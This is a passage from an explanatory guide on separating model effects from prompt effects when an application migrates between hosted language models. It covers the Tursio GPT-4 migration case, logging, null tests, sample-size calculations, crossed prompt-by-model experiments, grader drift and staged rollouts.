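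Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI announced that model's retirement with a year's notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired with three months' notice. Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, ran the company's regression tests on all three models with the original prompts, then rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1:

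| | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 100% | 98% | 97.3% |
| New prompts | not reported | 100% | not reported |

The prompts were unchanged, so the fall from 100% to 98% is the model effect under the old prompts, plus any effect of chance or the serving layer. The paper does not give the number of tests. The two lower figures could come from 6 and 8 failures out of 300, or 60 and 80 out of 3,000. With 300 tests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview would differ by two failures, and a second run might reverse their order.

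Tursio's developers had adjusted the old prompts on GPT-4-32k until the tests passed, so any other model could only match its 100% score or fall below it. The result shows that the old prompts suited GPT-4-32k better on these tests, not that it was the better model.

### What failed, and how Tursio repaired it

Some failures occurred on both newer models. They left out sorting or grouping that a question implied, invented columns that did not exist in the database, and missed filters that they should have inferred. They also took a column named `TIMES_LATE` to be about time. Other failures were specific to one model:

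- GPT-4.1 did not sort by date when a question said "over time" or "last three months". It tended to select only what the question mentioned, and it shortened column names until they no longer matched the database.
- GPT-4.5-preview returned answers in the wrong format, which Tursio's parser could not read. It also added comments such as "could not find" and sorted results when nobody had asked for it.

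Many of these fit what Yang and colleagues found about unstated requirements. Tursio's old prompt for finding filters contained instructions to extract them, write column names with underscores and leave the names unquoted, followed by examples. It had no instruction about filters that a question only implied, but GPT-4-32k inferred them anyway. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 warns that the model follows instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less.

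The new prompt prescribes an exact output format and has eight rules, including that the model must infer implied columns, look at the most similar example to infer implied filters, keep to the words of the question, and return an empty list if there are no filters. In two of the three worked examples that follow, the dates run backward, from 2018 to 2009, so no record could match both conditions. If Tursio uses the prompt as published, its tests passed despite these dates, so a score of 100% may reveal little about what the tests leave out.

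For future migrations, Tripathi and colleagues built a second set of 110 questions from customers' past use, graded as easy, moderate or hard. The hard ones include questions with implied operations that had failed on earlier model changes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model and note which tasks fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the vendor's prompting guide for the new model as a reference.
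4. Run the questions again, and repeat the rewriting until all of them pass.
5. Run the regression tests for the current product. If any fail, add to the 110 questions and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. A two-month migration would use up all of Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days. The new prompts scored 100% because the procedure ends only when every test passes.

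### The missing run on the old model

Tripathi and colleagues report no run of the new prompts on GPT-4-32k. If *u* is the percentage they would have scored there, then

interaction = 100 − *u* − 98 + 100 = 102 − *u*.

Since *u* can't exceed 100, the interaction is at least 2 points. But this minimum comes from the ceiling on the scores. The old prompts already passed every test on GPT-4-32k, so no rewrite could have shown an improvement there.

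How Tursio should understand its repair depends on how the new prompts would have scored on GPT-4-32k, which is unknown. If they would also have scored 100%, the old prompts were incomplete, and Tursio could have written the clearer instructions years earlier and perhaps avoided the failures. If they would have scored 95%, the interaction would be 7 points, and Tursio would have replaced prompts suited to one model with prompts suited to another. It should then expect similar trouble at the next retirement. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

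One of the paper's lessons is that GPT-4 works best with flexible prompts, whereas newer models need structured ones. The claim about newer models has some support, because the structured prompts did better on GPT-4.1. The claim about GPT-4 would need the missing run of the structured prompts on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI had already shut down by the time the paper appeared in July 2025.

The authors all work at Tursio and had an interest in presenting the migration as a success. They state that language models helped to generate more than 30% of the text. Some of the paper's technical background is also unreliable. For instance, it gives GPT-4's context window as 8,000 tokens, although the product had run on a version whose name refers to 32,000. The lists of failures are more credible, since a company gains little from publishing its own product's mistakes, but readers can't check them without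 the tests.

Tursio will soon have to move its new prompts to a different model, because OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on January 14, 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

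## How a team can test which change caused a regression

Tursio never learned how its new prompts would have worked on GPT-4-32k, and nobody could find out after OpenAI shut that model down. While both the old and new models are available, a team can test all four combinations of prompt and model, provided it has kept the right records and uses enough questions.

Suppose the shoe shop has moved its bot to a new model and, in the same release, added four lines to its refund instructions. Complaints have risen, and the vendor will retire the old model in six weeks. The team has 600 saved customer questions that it did not use when writing the new lines. An answer counts as right if it has the correct facts and fewer than 100 words.

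### What to record with every reply

The team can compare releases only if it knows exactly what was running on a given day. With every reply, it should store:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| A hash of the prompt template (a short code computed from the text) | A change in the hash dates every new prompt version |
| The model name in the reply as well as in the request | An alias or an automatic fallback can bring in a different model |
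| The backend fingerprint, where the vendor returns one | A new value points to the serving layer |
| All settings, including those left at their defaults | A new model can bring new defaults |
| The harness version | New code can alter the input or misread the reply |
| The full request and the raw reply | The team can replay the request and grade the reply again later |

The requested model name and the name of the model that answered can differ for ordinary reasons. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, a request for `gpt-5.6` goes to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 describes an option that reruns refused requests on another model, such as Opus 4.8 for refusals on cybersecurity grounds. A team that stored only the requested name would count the other model's answers as Opus 5's.

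A team's log records the settings it sent, but the vendor may not have applied them. The developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that two newer Gemini models, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash, accept temperature, top_p and top_k in requests but ignore them. The shop's log could therefore show a temperature of 0.2 for both models when only the old one used it.

Storing the raw reply helps a team separate model faults from harness faults. Anthropic warns that, with thinking turned on, a reply from Opus 5 can begin with an empty block reserved for the model's reasoning. Code that takes the first block as the answer will then break, and customers might receive blank messages. If the shop had stored only the text its code extracted, the new model would seem to have stopped answering.

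### Running the unchanged system twice

Before comparing releases, the team should run the same release twice on the same questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Since nothing has changed, the difference between the two runs should be zero on average, and any variation is noise.

In the shop's null test, the new release answers 511 of the 600 questions correctly the first time and 509 the second. Ten answers go from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, so 3% of the answers flip even though nothing has changed. If the team later compares two prompts and finds 18 flips, it has no evidence that the prompts differ. The old release needs a null test too, because one model's answers may vary more than another's.

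The null test is still needed when the temperature is set to 0. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times at that setting. The number of distinct replies was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI, and 9% for a small Llama model run locally, which would be about seven and three distinct replies in 30 runs. These figures are rough because the paper is inconsistent about which Llama model it used, and two differently worded replies can both be right.

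The team also has to decide what counts as one item. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but counted each question as one item in the statistics, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If three of the shop's test questions come from a single conversation, the team should count them as one item, or it will underestimate the noise.

### Questions, wording and repeated runs

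Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between repeated runs.

Some of the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of questions, because another 600 might have been easier or harder. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces only the uncertainty that comes from results varying when the same question is repeated.

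Giving both releases the same questions removes much of the variation between questions. If A and B are their scores on a question, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Two models usually do poorly on the same questions, so their scores have positive covariance, and pairing the scores by question makes the difference between the models less noisy. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With separate samples, two models must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

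Wording is another source of variation, and estimates of its size differ widely. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to test questions, such as typos, extra spaces and rewordings, that left the right answer the same. These changes account for roughly half of the variance in right and wrong answers for most open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each version once, so these shares also include run-to-run noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variance on a general-knowledge test to wording, and about 80% to the questions themselves.

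Romanou and colleagues' figure is for individual answers, whereas Messing's is for the average over 200 questions and four wordings, where many individual flips cancel out. Messing also required every wording to keep the same answer format, which excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to that wording were cut off. If Messing had included it and marked those replies wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70%.

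If temperature and grading stay the same, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score simplifies to

Var(average) = σ²_question / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_question×wording / (NV) + σ²_run / (NVR),

for *N* questions, *V* wordings and *R* runs of each. More questions do nothing to reduce the second term. For the shop, this matters only if it wants a general conclusion. To find out whether one exact text did harm, it compares that text with the old one, and wording is the thing under test. To conclude that detailed refund instructions do harm, it has to try several wordings of them.

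### How many questions the test needs

A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none. The two requirements enter the formulas as (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. For an accuracy *p* of 90% and a difference *δ* of 3 points, the numbers are:

| Comparison | Questions per cell | Result |
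|---|---|---|
| Two cells, different questions in each | 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ² | about 1,570 |
| Two cells, same questions, share *f* = 5% flips | 7.85 × (f − δ²) / δ² | about 430 |
| Interaction, different questions in each cell | 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) / δ² | about 3,140 |
| Interaction, same questions, share *g* = 10% affected | 7.85 × (g − δ²) / δ² | about 860 |

In the second row, a 3-point loss with 5% flips means 4% of the answers break and 1% improve. Measuring an interaction takes twice as many independent questions as measuring a simple difference because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. In the last row, an affected question is one where the prompt change alters the result on one model but not on the other. The first and third rows assume a score of 90% in every cell. If one of the two cells in the first row is at 87% instead, the number of questions needed rises to about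 1,770.

A team can use fewer questions if it runs each one several times. Suppose 5% of answers flip between two prompts, and noise alone flips 3% in the null test. With five runs per question in each cell, the noise part falls from 0.03 to 0.006, and the team needs about 220 questions instead of 430, but 1,100 replies per cell instead of 430. Repeating questions therefore makes sense when good test questions are scarce, but if replies are expensive, it is better to add questions.

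With 600 questions and 5% flips, the shop has enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 points.

### Replaying the same questions through all four combinations

The team sends each question through all four combinations within a few minutes, in random order, so that a passing fault in the serving layer does not look like a worse model. It keeps the tools, the conversation history and, where possible, the settings the same. The results are:

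| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 540 (90.0%) | 537 (89.5%) |
| New prompt | 546 (91.0%) | 510 (85.0%) |

The release lowered accuracy by 5 points. The new prompt raised accuracy by 1 point on the old model but lowered it by 4.5 points on the new model, an interaction of −5.5 points.

To check whether the loss on the new model could be chance, the team uses McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. If the two prompts were equally good, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. The new prompt broke 39 answers and fixed 12, so

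χ² = (39 − 12)² / (39 + 12) = 14.3.

Chance would produce a value this large about twice in 10,000 tests. On the old model, the new prompt fixed 14 answers and broke eight. With so few changed answers, it is better to calculate the probability directly, as for coin tosses. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time, so the team has no good evidence that the new prompt helped the old model.

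To estimate the interaction, the team calculates the same four-part sum for each question. The sum is −1 for 49 questions, +1 for 16 and 0 for the rest. The average is −33 / 600, or −5.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −8.1 to −2.9 points. The prompt change clearly had a different effect on the two models.

With the old prompt, the new model scored half a point lower than the old model, but this doesn't prove that the models are equally good. Kaplan argues that a report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. Here the new model broke 20 answers and fixed 17, which gives a confidence interval from −2.5 to +1.5 points, so it could still be 2.5 points worse.

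A colleague then rewords the four new lines twice, keeping their content the same. On the new model, these versions score 506 and 514. Both are far below the old prompt's 537, so the regression comes from something in the lines' content rather than their wording.

The results may not hold at a different reasoning effort from the one the team used. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice and found that, when the model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior worsened steadily as the share of harmful examples grew. Such training is a more drastic change than most updates, but the finding shows that a difference can be missed at one setting and appear at another. If the shop later lowers the effort to save money, it should repeat the test.

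### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The team now knows that the new lines do harm on the new model, but not which of them is responsible. Like Anthropic's engineers in the Claude Code case, it removes one line at a time and runs the 600 questions again:

| Line removed from the new prompt, on the new model | Right answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | |
| "State the refund period first" | 507 | −0.5 points |
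| "Explain every condition that applies" | 540 | +5.0 points |
| "Name the payment method" | 508 | −0.3 points |
| "Offer to start the refund" | 511 | +0.2 points |

With four comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The team can allow for this by requiring a p-value below 1.25% for each line. Removing the second line easily meets that standard, since it fixes 38 answers and breaks eight (χ² = 19.6).

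Two further runs support the result. Adding the same line to the old prompt lowers the score on the new model from 537 to 514, so the line does harm even without the other three. On 300 fresh questions, removing the line from the new prompt raises the score from 254 to 269. The team used fresh questions because it had chosen this line for its large effect, which chance may have exaggerated. If no single removal had helped, the team would next have removed the lines in pairs, since two lines can each cause the same fault.

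The rejected answers confirm the cause. The new model covers the conditions anyway, and with the line it often exceeds a hundred words.

The team can now compare the possible repairs:

| Repair | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Return to the old model, keep the new prompt | 546 |
| Keep the new model, remove the line | 540 |
| Keep the new model, return to the old prompt | 537 |

The first option would last only six weeks. The other two differ by three answers, which is well within random variation, so the team can choose between them for other reasons. The team removes the line and keeps the rest of the new instructions, which its support staff had asked for.

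### When the grader is also a hosted model

A script can count the words in an answer, but the shop uses a second language model, the grader, to check the facts. If the vendor changes the grader between two tests, the scores can differ even though the bot is the same.

OpenAI's *Evaluations Example*, a tutorial on catching a harmful prompt change, uses undated names for both the application's model and the grader. This does little harm when the two runs are minutes apart, but a team that reused the code months later could not rule out a change in either model. The tutorial also has only ten test items, so even if no summary improved, at least six would have to get worse for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Ten items are enough for the tutorial, where the developer deliberately asks for overlong summaries, but not for a typical edit.

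Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. But a constant bias can still distort the comparison when the answers differ in the feature that the grader favors. If the shop's grader scores long answers too high, it will overrate the wordier model in every test. To check for such a bias, the team has people grade 50 answers from each of the four cells. The grader disagrees with them on two, three, two and four answers, which gives no sign of a large bias toward one cell, although 50 answers per cell are too few to rule out a small one.

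Averaging several grades for each answer would not remove such a bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that repeated grading makes a model's scores more consistent but no more accurate. It also found that upgrading the grader to another model in the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

The size of the shift is not the only problem. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade proposals for machine learning research. They distinguish three ways in which a new grader can differ, each with its own remedy:

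| Change in the grader | How it appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It is stricter or more lenient throughout | The average moves but the ranking stays the same | Convert the scores to the old scale |
| It weighs the criteria differently | Items change places in the ranking | Grade the old items again |
| It no longer tells good from bad | Most items get the same score | Do not use it |

Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Rewording the grading prompt partly restored the spread of its scores but had no effect on the previous version of the model. The effect of the grader's prompt therefore depended on its model, as can also happen in an application. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on proposals of known quality are enough to identify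 the type of change. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing some of their data, but the check gave the correct diagnosis on two later pairs of hosted models.

Even a frozen grader can come to agree less with people when the cases change, for example because customers ask new kinds of questions or the company changes its policies. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". A crossed test with fixed questions avoids it, but a live quality score does not.

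*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell a worse product from a changed grader in live monitoring. The current grader rescores a fixed set of human-labeled answers at regular intervals. Because the answers and labels stay the same, only a change in the grader can systematically alter how well its scores match the labels. Li replaced one Gemini grader with another to imitate a silent update, and the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. If both the product and the grader appear to change within a set window, the method attributes the change to the grader, so it could hide a real product fault that occurs at the same time.

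The shop pins the grader to one version, grades all four cells in one session without telling the grader which cell an answer came from, and includes 50 human-labeled answers each time. An open model whose weights the team stores itself would be a safer grader, because a hosted version can become unavailable, as one did during the essay audit before the researchers had finished. Keeping the stored replies also lets the shop grade them again if it ever has to change its grader.

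### Vendors' advice on what to change first

Vendors' migration guides disagree about whether to change the prompt along with the model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* tells developers to replace the model name first, edit only the prompts directly tied to it, and leave pinned evaluation baselines unchanged. Its *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends changing only the model name and then running the existing tests if the application has short, explicit prompts and simple tasks.

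OpenAI's separate guide to using GPT-5.5 recommends the opposite approach, telling developers to treat it as "a new model family to tune for" and start from a fresh baseline (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* explains that developers should start with the smallest prompt that does the job, then tune the reasoning effort, tool descriptions and output format.

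Google's advice is closer to changing one thing at a time. *Gemini migration guide*, a post on Google's developer forum, recommends repeating the evaluations on the new model, then testing it under load, and editing the prompts only if performance drops. For applications moving from Gemini 1.x, Google Cloud adds that the test data should let developers assess each component separately.

Changing only the model name shows how the old prompt performs on the new model, which the team needs to know to separate the effects of the model change and the prompt change. Starting from scratch may produce a better prompt, especially if the old one is full of corrections for an old model's behavior. A team can do both by running the old prompt on the new model and saving the results before rewriting the prompt. This adds one run of the test set.

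A coding agent can easily skip that run. According to Willison, OpenAI suggests having Codex migrate a project to GPT-5.5, and the guide Codex follows includes light instructions for rewriting prompts. The developer can ask for the new model name and the prompt edits in separate commits, and run the tests between them.

The same principle applies to settings. For a move from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises keeping the current reasoning effort as the baseline and comparing it with the next lower level. If a request omits the effort, GPT-5.6 uses medium, so a team that relied on a different default would change both the effort and the model without noticing.

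Some changes can't be tested separately. If the new model rejects part of the old request or returns replies in a new format, the team has to adapt its harness before it can run the old prompt. The team should make only the edits needed for compatibility and count them as part of the model change.

### Releasing one change at a time

Saved questions may not represent what customers ask next month, so the team also needs to release the changes cautiously. It first gives a random tenth of its customers the new model with the old prompt, while another random tenth keeps the old model and old prompt as a comparison group. If the results are acceptable, the team moves everyone to the new model and then tries the new prompt on a random group.

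Changing the model first makes sense here because only the model has a retirement date. The shop can edit its prompt at any time, but it has only six weeks to compare the two models on live traffic. If the old prompt had failed badly on the new model, the team would have had to release both changes to customers together and rely on the replay to separate their effects.

Small regressions are hard to detect from live complaints. To distinguish 42 complaints per thousand conversations from 55, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 4,300 conversations in each group. A small business might take weeks to collect them.

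Checking the result every day and stopping as soon as it looks significant greatly increases the risk of a false alarm. Li simulated a common practice in which a monitor tests the gap between the grader's scores and human labels at the 5% level after every new observation. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The shop can avoid this by choosing the end date in advance and testing the result only then.

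The team can instead use a method designed for continuous checking, like the one in Li's monitor. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and stakes part of it on each new observation, betting that the score has moved. If nothing has changed, the money doesn't tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the alarm goes off only at 20 units, the team can check as often as it likes and still keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

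### Cost, and agent sessions that diverge

A full crossed test costs little when the answers are short, although cost is the most common objection to it. Li's more expensive grader cost $0.00156 per call, so grading the shop's 2,400 replies would cost less than $4 at that price. Writing 600 questions and deciding what counts as a right answer takes much more effort, but the team can reuse that work.

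The number of replies needed grows quickly as more things change. With four changes in one release, the shop would need 9,600. Messing recommends a small pilot across the factors that vary in practice to find which ones matter. On a safety test with 141 items, using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five wordings and three graders eight times cost 120 times as much as the test with one of each, and reduced the error by only another 5%.

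A pilot can miss a rare interaction. The team can also start by testing some changes together, with the new model and its new effort setting as one change and the prompt and harness as another. If one pair is harmless with both the old and new versions of the other, the team has less reason to split it. But opposite effects within a pair could cancel out, so if the pair matters to many customers, it may still be worth testing its two changes separately.

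Agents present a harder problem. If the shop's bot can look up orders and issue refunds, one different action early in a session changes everything that follows, and the team can't replay the rest of the old session exactly. It has two imperfect options:

- It can give each combination the same recorded history up to a certain point and grade only the next action. This keeps the inputs identical, but it cannot show whether the agent would have recovered from a mistake. The recorded history also comes from one particular release, and the other combinations might never have reached that point.
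- It can start each combination from the same state in a copy of the shop's database and grade the final result. This is closer to what customers experience, but the sessions differ more, so the team needs more tasks or more runs of each.

Agent tests often have too few tasks to detect small differences. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line, has 89 tasks. According to Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference between two models is about √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the share of tasks completed and N is the number of tasks. For agents that complete about half of the tasks, this is 5.3 percentage points, so a difference would have to exceed about 10 points to be statistically significant.

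The harness also matters more for an agent. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 Terminal-Bench trials of 17 models with six harnesses and found that the interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The intervals on the public leaderboard, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once Messing allowed for differences between tasks and harnesses, none of the pairs was clearly separate. If a team changes its agent's harness and model together, a difference of a few points could easily come from how well the two suit each other.

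### Substitutes for a retired model

If the shop had waited until the old model was gone, it could no longer have run the old column of the table. Three kinds of evidence can fill part of the gap:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored questions and replies from the old release | The model effect under the old prompt, once the team grades old and new replies together | How the new prompt would have worked on the old model |
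| Plain probe prompts that nobody edits | When the hosted model changed, and how it changed on simple tasks | The size of the change under the application's own prompt |
| An open-weight model that the team runs itself | Whether the new prompt also does harm on another model; whether the grader has changed | How the retired model would have reacted |

Stored replies are the most useful of these. With them, the shop would still know three of its four scores: 90.0% for the old release, 89.5% for the old prompt on the new model and 85.0% for the new release. It could still find the harmful line, remove it and check the repair as before. It would lack only the 91.0% for the new prompt on the old model, so it could not tell whether the line had been harmful from the start or had worked well with the old model and hurt only the new one.

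Apart from any change in the serving layer since the team saved the old model's replies, the main risk is that those replies cover unrepresentative questions. If the team saved replies only from conversations that led to complaints, the old model will seem worse than it was.

Probe prompts should be short, with answers that a script can check, such as "How many days are there between March 3 and March 17?" The team runs them every week from the start, without changing them. The endpoint tests described earlier detect smaller changes, but probes give a rough idea of what has changed. They don't reliably show how large a regression is. A probe without a step-by-step prompt would have missed GPT-4's decline on happy-number questions in 2023, which appeared only with that prompt.

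An open-weight model can serve as a control because the vendor cannot change or withdraw weights the team has stored. If the shop's new prompt also lowered the score by about 4 points on such a model, the team would have some reason to think the prompt was bad in general. If it made no difference, the more likely cause would be the combination of the prompt and the new model. Neither result would be strong evidence about the retired model, since the same edit can have different effects even on models that agree on most answers.

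The control is more reliable for checking the rest of the test. If the shop runs the same questions and prompt on the control every month, the scores should stay level. A fall beyond the usual noise would have to come from the grader or the team's own software, and the team would know to check those before blaming the hosted model. The team still needs a null test for the control, because even Nicholson's local model, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0, did not always give the same reply.
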